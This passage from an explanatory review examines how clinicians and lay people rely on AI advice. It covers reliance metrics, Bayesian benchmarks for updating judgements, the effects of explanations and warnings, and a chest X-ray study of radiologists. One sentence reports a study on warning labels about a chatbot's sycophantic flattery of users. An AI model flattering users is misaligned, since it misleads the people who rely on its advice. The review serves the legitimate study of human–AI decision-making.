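| Ulcerative colitis activity | 27% | 45% | 58% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 53% | 42% | 69% | 77% | 64% |

The first three columns of percentages cover only disagreements. In six of the seven studies, RSR was higher than RAIR, so clinicians were better at keeping right answers than at giving up wrong ones. In four, they would have resolved more disagreements correctly by always following the AI. The spine results, which look the most impressive, deserve the most caution because their counts add up to 288, whereas seven orthopaedists judging 12 images would give 84. The ECG counts add up to 840, twice what the described design would produce.

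Dermatologists in the study mentioned earlier, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, resembled the knee radiologists. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched from a wrong answer to its right one in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%). In these disagreements, they therefore gave up 14% of their right answers but only 10% of their wrong ones. The paper nevertheless reports that participants were less likely to follow advice when it was wrong. That comparison presumably includes cases where the dermatologists had agreed with the AI from the start, which would be more common when the AI was right.

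People who are better at resisting wrong advice can perform worse overall. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analyses an experiment in which non-experts classified art with AI advice that was wrong in five trials and right in 19. Participants who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Many of them probably distrusted the AI in general. A study that tested only their response to wrong advice would have rated them the best users of the system.

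### Sensible choices that turn out wrong

RAIR and RSR score each choice by its outcome, which the expert could not know at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to such definitions in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose, for example, that when an expert and a model disagree about a certain type of scan, the model is right 90% of the time. An expert with no further evidence does best to follow the model every time. In 100 such disagreements, 10 of these choices will be wrong and RSR will be 0%, even though the expert had no better option.

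Guo and colleagues add that scoring by outcome can lead to contradictory conclusions. In the hundred invented cases, an expert might follow the model in 26 of the 29 disagreements and reject its prediction only in three where it is right. This expert would score 82, below the 85 from always following the model, which suggests too little reliance. But 12 of the expert's 15 errors in these disagreements would come from accepting wrong predictions, which suggests too much reliance.

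Their solution separates how often the expert follows the model from how well the expert chooses when to follow it. Their "reliance level" is the switch fraction described in the previous section. They compare it with that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given what is visible. Overreliance means following the model more often than this decision-maker would, and underreliance means following it less often.

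A difference in reliance level may matter a great deal or hardly at all. If expert and model are both guessing, following the model always, never or half the time gives the same result. Guo and colleagues therefore measure what the expert loses in score. The score can be the number of right answers, or it can penalise a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. They calculate four scores:

- The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall.
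- The rational benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the real expert did.
- The behavioural score is what the real expert achieved.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers. Reliance loss is the share of this gap that the expert loses by following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the further loss from following it on the wrong cases, however often the expert follows it.

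### Reliance loss and discrimination loss in one hundred cases

Suppose that the 29 disagreements in the invented example involve two kinds of scan, and that the expert can see which is which.

| Disagreements about | Number | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Blurred scans | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The baseline is the 85 right answers that come from always following the model. A rational decision-maker follows the model on clear scans and the expert on blurred ones. That gives the right answer in the 68 cases where both are right, the 16 clear scans where only the model is right, and the 8 blurred scans where only the expert is right. The benchmark is therefore 92 right answers, 7 more than the baseline.

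This decision-maker follows the model in 20 of the 29 disagreements, or 69%. The model is wrong in four of those 20, so RSR is only 8/12, or 67%. Scoring by outcome counts overreliance in a third of the cases where it was possible, although nobody with the same information could have done better.

The three experts each followed the model in only 13 disagreements. Someone limited to 13 would do best to follow it only on clear scans, where the model is right 80% of the time. On average, this gives 10.4 right answers from those 13 scans, 1.4 from the other seven clear scans and 8 from the blurred ones. Adding the 68 shared right answers gives a mis-reliant benchmark of 87.8. Reliance loss is (92 − 87.8) / 7 = 0.60 for all three experts.

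| Expert | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Second | 83 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Third | 77 | 0.60 | 1.54 |

The first expert follows the model in the right cases but too rarely, and might improve just by learning that the model is right more often than they are. That information would help the third expert much less, because they follow the model in the wrong cases and lose more than the whole gain available. They need a way to recognise the scans on which the model fails. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, these remedies can overlap, since an aid that reduces one loss will often change the other.

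### What the calculation needs

To tell whether agreement was warranted, researchers need the expert's initial judgement, the model's prediction, the expert's final judgement and the right answer for every case, as in a study of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). They also need a record of what the expert could see, and enough similar cases to estimate how often the expert and the model are each right. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants, giving 4,000 decisions.

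The last requirement is the hardest to meet because every real scan is different. A computer that treats each scan as its own category will match whoever was right in every case. In the invented example, the benchmark would then be 97, the number of cases where at least one party was right. No decision-maker could count on reaching that, and comparing experts with it would greatly exaggerate their losses. Guo and colleagues use a benchmark calculated this way as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they sort cases into a limited number of groups and use data held back from the sorting to check that the resulting score is realistic.

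Their method also assumes that the final judgement is one of the two original answers. This suits yes/no questions better than sales forecasts or probabilities, which need a different kind of benchmark because an expert can choose a value between the two.

The method changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. Their main analysis used the upper bound, which tends to inflate this kind of loss, but they reached the same conclusions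 after grouping the questions.

In a second reanalysed experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from seeing their answers, so participants had almost no opportunity to show good judgement about when to overrule the AI. Researchers can discover this in a pilot study by comparing the baseline with the benchmark before they test any aid.

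### Why an aid raises accuracy

Designers often add explanations, confidence figures or warnings to help people decide when to follow a model. These aids can raise accuracy by helping people judge which recommendations to accept, or simply by leading them to follow a good model more often. Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of adherence, which is the share of recommendations people accept, from its quality, which is how well they choose the ones to accept.

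They give a hypothetical example in which a model is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people accept half its recommendations at random and are right in 50% of cases. One explanation leads them to accept only 30% of the recommendations, all correct, which raises accuracy to 60%. Another leads them to accept 90% and reject only correct ones, which also raises accuracy to 60%. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy. But the first helps people recognise correct advice, while people given the second would do better to accept every recommendation.

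Schoeffer and colleagues score quality from 0 to 1, according to where people's accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible at their level of adherence. The first explanation scores 1 and the second scores 0. But the scale is awkward for comparing conditions with different adherence. With this model, someone who accepts recommendations at random would score 0.7 when accepting fewer than 30% of them, but 0.3 when accepting more than 70%.

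A safer check is to compare accuracy with what random acceptance would produce. If people accept a share *A* of recommendations from a model that is right with probability *p*, random acceptance gives:

expected accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

When the model's accuracy *p* is above one half, people's accuracy rises with the rate *A* at which they accept its predictions, even if they learn nothing about when the model fails.

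### Explanations

This is roughly what happened in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in online used-car listings were reasonable. All the participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers. They saw the verdict of an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both. The table compares those who saw only the overall verdict with those who saw everything.

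| Share of all decisions | Verdict only | Verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict accepted | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Right verdict rejected | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong verdict accepted | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Wrong verdict rejected | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, a gain of about 5 percentage points. But the second group also accepted more of the AI's verdicts, 74.1% against 64.9%. By the formula above, that increase in acceptance would by itself raise accuracy by 4.6 points, leaving about half a point for better choices. Mishra and colleagues likewise conclude that the extra information made people follow the AI more without helping them to spot its errors. They did not record initial judgements, so they cannot identify which accepted verdicts participants would have reached anyway.

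Schemmer and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result when they tested their own measures. They analysed answers from 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and received advice from software that was right half the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it. RSR was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. They argue from these results that the explanations did more than make people follow the advice more often.

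The figures support this only weakly. Without explanations, participants followed 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. With explanations, they followed 39% and 31%. The gap between right and wrong widened by about 7 percentage points, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the change.

Explanations may be even more persuasive when they come with references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported the answer, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, with a RAIR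 of 64% and an RSR of 65%.

These averages hide a sharp split, depending on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93/121 = 77% | 8/23 = 35% |
| None supports the answer | 17/50 = 34% | 23/25 = 92% |

Chanda and colleagues describe the drop in RSR from 92% to 35% as a safety risk. Guo and colleagues' objection applies here, because apparent support was a useful clue. In these disagreements, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a source seemed to support it and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Following a supported answer was usually sensible, so physicians may have given up some of the 15 right answers by following a good policy. By the same reasoning, they were too reluctant to follow unsupported answers, since two-thirds of those were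 right.

Persuasion remains a concern. When a source seemed to support the answer, physicians switched to 77% of the right answers but also abandoned their own right answer for 65% of the wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The study also did not establish that the sources caused the switching, because apparent support was not assigned at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

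### Warnings

A warning can also fail by making people reject good advice along with bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 US crowdworkers, who answered logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, selected so that about half of it was good. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify it, a third saw it with the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

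The three aids generally reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice. On the reasoning questions, withholding the answer and highlighting both made people better at resisting wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often, though not significantly so in statistical terms. On the bean estimates, people who saw the disclaimer moved their estimates less towards the advice, but none of the three aids made people better at choosing when to follow it.

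The disclaimer did better on the reasoning questions, where it reduced both overreliance and underreliance. However, each participant answered only two of these questions, and the researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore a message that never changes. Their RSR figures are also not comparable with Schemmer's, because on a question with five options they count a participant as correctly self-reliant for rejecting wrong advice, even if the participant chooses a different wrong answer.

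Other tests of warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, telling participants the AI's error rate, or just that it could make mistakes, helped them calibrate their reliance in two experiments. In a third, a general warning did not stop participants from following the AI's wrong suggestions, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels about a chatbot's tendency to flatter changed how users saw it but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

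The evidence on aids in general is no more consistent. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classed the effect of aids on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six. Most of the studies recruited novices, so they don't show whether experts, who have more knowledge to check an explanation against, would use the same aids better.

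## Comparing experts with an ideal use of both judgements

The rational decision-maker that Guo and colleagues use as a benchmark can only choose between the expert's answer and the model's. When experts report probabilities, researchers can apply a stricter test by checking whether the final probability is the one the combined evidence supports. The standard for this test is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

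### One case in log-odds

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist examines one patient's X-ray, estimates the probability of the condition at 0.3, and then sees that the model's estimate is 0.8.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so an expert can add up the evidence in log-odds. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it.

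| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Radiologist's initial judgement | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Model's prediction | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |

With no evidence about this patient, the model would predict the base rate, which is odds of 0.25. Its evidence has raised the odds to 4, a factor of 16, or an increase of 2.77 on the log-odds scale.

If the radiologist's evidence is independent of the model's, the radiologist should add all of this, which gives −0.85 + 2.77 = 1.92, a probability of 0.87. This is higher than the model's own 0.8 because the radiologist's 0.3 is also above the base rate, so both sources count in favour of the condition. Independence here means that, among patients who have the condition, one source's report doesn't help predict the other's, and that the same is true among patients who don't have it.

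But the radiologist's and the model's judgements are based on the same X-ray. Suppose both reflect a shadow that by itself multiplies the odds by 4, which is half of the model's evidence on the log-odds scale. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, and is at a probability of only 0.3 because of something reassuring in the patient's notes. The radiologist should therefore add only the other half of the model's evidence, which gives log-odds of −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54, or a probability of 0.63.

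The three starting numbers are the same in both versions of the case, but the ideal weight of advice is 1.15 in the first and 0.66 in the second. The starting numbers alone are therefore not enough to determine how far the radiologist should adjust their estimate.

### Weights on the model's evidence and the expert's own

To describe how real experts depart from Bayes' rule, Agarwal and colleagues adapt an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

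final log-odds = *b* × (model's evidence) + *d* × (expert's initial log-odds)

An expert who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the model's evidence that is new. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*. Because these definitions compare the two weights only with each other, an expert with *b* = *d* = 0.5 shows neither bias nor neglect, but still gives probabilities too close to 50% in most cases.

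A separate mistake, called signal dependence neglect, is to treat overlapping evidence as independent. In the worked case, the radiologist would make this mistake by counting all 2.77 of the model's evidence when only 1.39 is new. The two mistakes can cancel out. A radiologist who counted the shadow twice but gave the model's evidence a weight of only 0.5, with *d* = 1, would reach the right answer, 0.63.

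### Why neglect is harmless and ignoring overlap is not

Suppose an expert allows correctly for overlap and gives full weight to their own evidence (*d* = 1), but gives the model's evidence a weight between 0 and 1. Their final probability then lies between their initial judgement and the Bayesian answer. Doctors act when the probability passes some threshold. If this expert crosses the threshold after seeing the prediction, someone following Bayes' rule would have crossed it too, because they would have moved further in the same direction. The model can therefore change this expert's decision only to the one the evidence supports.

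A single patient may still turn out badly, but on average seeing the prediction can't make the expert's decisions worse. An expert who gives the prediction too little weight misses some of the possible improvement. With a weight of 0.26 on the new evidence, the radiologist in the worked case would raise the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.38, although the evidence supports 0.63. A doctor who treats patients when the probability is above 50% would then leave this patient untreated.

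The guarantee fails if *d* differs from 1. With *d* = 0.88, a radiologist whose estimate is 0.32 moves to 0.34 even if they learn nothing new from the model. If they act on estimates above one third, this shift alone changes their decision. The guarantee also fails under automation bias, because a weight above 1 can move the expert past a threshold when the evidence does not justify crossing it.

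Ignoring overlap can also move the expert in the wrong direction, which is worse. Suppose a second patient has the same base rate of 20%. The radiologist and the model both use the shadow, which raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The radiologist sees nothing else and stays at 0.5, while the model also uses a reassuring sign and predicts 0.3. Since the model has used everything the radiologist has, the right answer is 0.3. But 0.3 is above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will think it supports the condition and go up to 0.63. Giving the model little weight reduces this error, but with *b* = 0.26 the radiologist still goes up, to 0.53.

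Double counting matters even more when a condition is rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. If the AI's flag repeats the doctor's, the probability stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who assumes the flags are independent will think it is 83%.

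### Results of the chest X-ray study

Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment with 227 radiologists partly to find out which of these mistakes professionals make. The main results in the August 2026 version concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The model had a 0.85 chance of ranking a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, a better score than 78% of the radiologists achieved. Statistically combining a radiologist's unaided probability estimate with the model's prediction raised the score to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added information to the model's predictions.

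Seeing the model's prediction brought the experts' probabilities 18% closer to it, cutting the average gap from about 21 to 17 percentage points. The experts also took about 4% longer.

Yet their answers were no better on average. Without the model or the clinical history, radiologists' probabilities differed from the panel's yes or no by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Seeing the prediction increased this error by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so an average improvement of more than about half a point is unlikely. Seeing the clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4%.

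The gains and losses from seeing the model's predictions cancel out on average. Radiologists became more accurate when the model was confident that a finding was absent, with a prediction below 20%, but less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Someone following Bayes' rule would not have got worse in either range, because they could give an uncertain prediction little weight.

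Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how ignoring overlap should affect them. It should help where the radiologist would move in the right direction without going too far, and harm where the radiologist would move in the wrong direction. A middle group contains readings where the radiologist might overshoot. The table shows how much seeing the prediction changed the error, in percentage points.

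| Expected effect of the model on an expert who ignores overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Under Bayes' rule | Under the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −1.8 |
| Either | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Harm | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | +2.3 |

The average of the observed changes, weighted by these shares, is almost zero, while Bayes' rule would have cut the error by nearly 8 points, or about a third. The fitted equation, whose weights are given below, predicts the correct direction of change in all three groups but only a fifth of the observed gain in the first group.

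Part of this pattern may come from ordinary inconsistency in radiologists' estimates. The grouping depends on the radiologist's unaided probability, and a radiologist whose first estimate happened to be unusually good will tend to do worse the second time, with or without a model. The same problem affects the study's finding that the model helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a condition was absent. It does not affect results grouped by the model's prediction, so the finding that uncertain predictions caused harm is more reliable.

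### The estimated weights

Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* and *d* from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the model. They fitted three versions of the equation, which assume that radiologists ignore overlap, allow for it within each finding, or also take account of the patient's other findings. The first version fitted far better, with a misfit score of 3.3 against 32 and 29 for the others. It gave *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, which means that the radiologists showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. In the other versions, *b* was 0.25 and 0.53, still well below *d*.

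With the weights from the best version, the radiologist in the first worked case ends at log odds of 0.26 × 2.77 − 0.88 × 0.85 = −0.03, a probability of about 0.49. The estimate rises from 0.3, as it should, but falls short of the 0.63 that Bayes' rule gives if half the evidence is shared, and far short of the 0.87 it gives if none is. For the second patient, the same weights move the radiologist's estimate from 0.50 to 0.53, when the right answer is 0.3.

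The real radiologists did something similar. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, their average probability estimate rose after they saw the prediction, whereas under Bayes' rule it should have fallen.

A low *b* could mean that radiologists combined the evidence badly or that they underestimated the model, and Agarwal and colleagues do not try to decide between these explanations. In the closing survey, only 16% thought the model inaccurate. But people can be slow to learn how good a model is. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction after seeing it succeed or fail, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies.

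Other clinicians seem to have done better. The 21 endoscopists in the previous section, who diagnosed colorectal lesions, took part in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), which used biopsies as its reference standard. Their accuracy rose from 77% without the AI's diagnosis to 80% with it. When they had disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 89% of the time if they judged its confidence to be very high, and 28% if they judged it very low. They could judge its confidence because the AI updated its diagnosis throughout each clip, and the diagnosis sometimes fluctuated.

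Reverberi and colleagues call the endoscopists' behaviour "Bayesian-like", but they recorded confidence in four grades and did not calculate what Bayes' rule would have required. Their results show that the endoscopists gave the AI more weight when it deserved more, but not whether they gave it the right amount. The session with the AI's diagnosis always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

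### Giving each case to the expert or the model

If radiologists gain nothing on average from seeing the model's predictions, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between the radiologists and the model. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division for airspace opacity. For each level of the model's prediction, they compared the total cost of using the model alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the model, and chose the option with the lowest. They counted $10 for the radiologist's time, nothing for the model's, and a varying amount for a missed finding.

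If a missed finding costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case alone. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to about 51%, most of them without seeing the model's prediction. When the model is confident that a finding is absent, radiologists do better with its prediction than without it, but the model alone does better still. When the model is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the model, and seeing its prediction makes them less accurate. Having a radiologist use the prediction is therefore the best choice in few cases.

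The division that minimises wrong decisions also saves $4.90 of the $10 per case compared with a radiologist reading everything alone. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, the best division would instead have them read most cases with the model once a missed finding was costly enough. Even at $10,000 per missed finding, 21% of cases would still go to the model alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision.

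This analysis uses the observed accuracy of each option rather than the estimates of *b* and *d*, so it would still hold if the updating equation were wrong. It is harder to apply to a whole patient, because the model may be confident about one finding and uncertain about another on the same X-ray, and a radiologist who has to open the image for the second saves little time on the first. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases where the model is uncertain may also read them differently.

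### How much depends on the panel

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the panel, and the model's lead over most radiologists disappears when accuracy is measured against the participants' own readings instead. If the participants were closer to the truth than the panel, giving the model little weight was less of a mistake than it seems.

The lack of a large average gain does not depend on the panel. Across the alternative standards, the effect of seeing the prediction ranged from a 0.6 percentage point reduction in error to a 1.9 point increase. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that yes/no accuracy on 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the model.

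The gain from the clinical history is less certain. The panel members had read the history, so radiologists who also read it might agree with them more without being closer to the truth. The history appeared to reduce the error by 1.4 points when the standard came from participants who had also seen it, but this gain disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. A standard set with the history may well be the better one, since the history contains information about the patient. But the experiment can't show how much of the gain is better accuracy and how much comes from having read the same history.

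The weights also depend on how radiologists use the probability scale. On average, they gave higher probabilities than the panel's answers justified, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the estimate after converting each initial probability into the frequency with which the panel found the condition. The weights became *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64, and the automation neglect almost disappeared. If the 0.3 in the first worked case is a converted figure, these weights raise the final probability from 0.49 to about 0.75, so the radiologist would have overshot 0.63 instead of falling short of it. The version in which radiologists ignore overlap still fitted best, so signal dependence neglect is the more robust of the two findings.

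### Estimating what the expert already knew

Nobody can directly observe which parts of an X-ray a radiologist has taken into account. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), some participants learned how often an AI was right about people over 21 and about people under 21, then judged ages from photographs with its help. They could not know how often it was right about faces that gave them the same impression as the one they were judging. Kovach and colleagues point out that, without an assumption about that rate, there is no single Bayesian answer to compare people with.

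Agarwal and colleagues assume that the probabilities a radiologist gives without the model, for all the findings on a patient's X-ray, capture everything the radiologist's evidence has in common with the model's. This could fail if, for example, two radiologists both report a 10% probability for a finding, but one saw a faint shadow and dismissed it while the other missed it. A high prediction from the model is more informative for the radiologist who missed the shadow, but the researchers treat the two alike unless their other answers differ.

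Given that assumption, they used a machine learning method to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the model's predictions, and treated the result as the Bayesian answer. They tested each prediction on patients left out of the training, but also used those patients to choose the method's settings, which they acknowledge may make the method look slightly too good. Keeping a separate set of readings for a final check would have been stricter, but they considered it infeasible because of the cost of recruiting radiologists. To allow for inconsistency in a radiologist's unaided readings, they also used other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays.

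In the versions compared, radiologists either allow fully for overlap, at least within a finding, or ignore it completely. No version covers a radiologist who allows for some of it, which seems the most natural guess. The data fit complete neglect better than full allowance, but they do not show that radiologists make no allowance at all.

A simpler benchmark needs no account of how the expert reasons. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, train one statistical model to predict the right answer from the expert's judgement alone, and another to predict it from that judgement and the AI's prediction together. They then score the best decisions based on each model. The difference between the two scores is the most that the AI could add for that expert, and it is close to zero if the AI only repeats what the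 expert knows. Researchers can't use this difference to identify which mistake prevents experts from gaining that much.

### Other explanations for the same readings

The radiologists lowered their estimates on average when the model was confident that a condition was absent. This can't be explained by a rule of only ever raising estimates, which radiologists might follow perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed diagnosis. Such a rule would explain why uncertain predictions pushed their estimates upwards. In its extreme form, radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the model's, but Agarwal and colleagues confirm that their equation fits better than this extreme rule.

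This check does not rule out a milder version, in which radiologists adjust their judgements in both directions but more readily upward than downward. In Reverberi's study, experienced endoscopists were more likely than novices to accept wrong advice that a lesion was precancerous, which Reverberi and colleagues interpret as caution about missing disease. Researchers could test for this asymmetry by estimating separate weights for evidence for a condition and evidence against it.

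The radiologists may have erred because the model's predictions were too high. In the largest of the three designs, the predictions averaged 31%, apparently for the same two findings that the panel judged present in 16% and 13% of cases. The comprehension test described an 80% prediction as meaning 80 cases in 100. A radiologist who took an inflated 40% at face value would raise an estimate that ought to fall, the same error as if they had ignored overlap. The cause matters because a hospital can correct inflated predictions before anyone sees them, whereas teaching radiologists to allow for overlap is much harder.

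People may also follow a different kind of rule. Kovach and colleagues collected 60,252 pairs of judgements from 377 US residents, who gave the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21 before and after an AI rated this as more or less likely. Fitting Grether's equation gave weights of 0.51 on the AI's evidence and 0.78 on the participants' own, which again looks like automation neglect. But other rules fitted better, including one in which people keep their estimate if it is already on the side the AI recommends, and otherwise move it part of the way to 50%.

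The two rules differ most when the AI contradicts someone who is nearly certain. If a person puts the probability at 1% and the AI answers "over 21", the equation predicts a final judgement of about 5%, while the alternative predicts about 28%. On average, participants made their largest changes in such cases, contrary to the equation. However, they were lay people who saw a verdict without a probability, and they left their estimate unchanged in 79% of trials. Agarwal and colleagues tried a more flexible, curved form of their equation and found that radiologists would act on nearly the same combinations of evidence under either form. This supports the equation near the point of decision, but provides little evidence about radiologists who start out almost certain.

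### A model from 2019

The radiologists saw predictions from CheXpert, a model that researchers at Stanford published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues first released their study in 2023, so the 2026 version still describes how radiologists responded to a model that is now old. The share of cases that a hospital should give to a model alone could be quite different with a newer model.

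Amin and colleagues show theoretically that if a model improves by extracting more from the same kind of evidence, the share of its evidence that the expert already has stays roughly constant. Suppose this share is three quarters, and the expert gives the model full weight but ignores the overlap. The table applies their formulas to invented quantities. The expert has 8 units of information, and knowing the base rate adds 2 for everyone. Lower figures are better.

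| Model's information | Error of expert alone | Error of expert with model | Error of model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| 6 units | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 10 units | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The weakest model makes the expert slightly worse, the middle model and the expert together beat either alone, and the strongest model does best without the expert. In this theory, a model can harm such an expert only if the expert already has more than half of the model's evidence. When the overlap is much higher, the pair is never best, and the best choice switches from the expert alone to the model alone as the model improves. Agarwal and colleagues found something close to this across their cases.

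A newer model might also use evidence that CheXpert could not, such as the clinical history. Its overlap with the radiologist would then change, and a radiologist who had learned to overrule the model because of the history would have less reason to do so.

Experts' reliance on a model can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The weight they gave the model was therefore probably not fixed, though this does not establish that they came to weigh its evidence correctly. A hospital that wanted to use figures like 0.26 and 0.88 would need to re-estimate them using its own model and radiologists who had already worked with it for some time.

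## What experiments with professionals find

In some experiments, working professionals accept predictions they should have rejected, while in others they ignore predictions that would have helped them. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study did both. They gave the model's evidence little weight overall, but its uncertain predictions still misled them. Most of these experiments took place in medicine, so their results may not apply to judges or forecasters.

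### Following wrong predictions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments on excessive reliance. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. For each scan they saw a simulated suggestion of a category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

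| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns includes both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the help given by right ones. If an inexperienced reader would have rated 60% of the scans correctly alone, right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40. The readers also had some reason to trust the system, since they had just seen it get ten scans in a row right.

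*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model and had experts judge every case alone first. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they assessed the same images again with the model's predictions. The model detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

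In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, participants switched to the model's side of the 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%. But in many of the 560, participants could not have made this mistake, because the model was right or they were already wrong. The endoscopists discussed earlier abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones in 5% of all readings, but in 36% of the readings where they could have done so. Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study could therefore have a strong tendency to follow wrong predictions despite the 7% rate.

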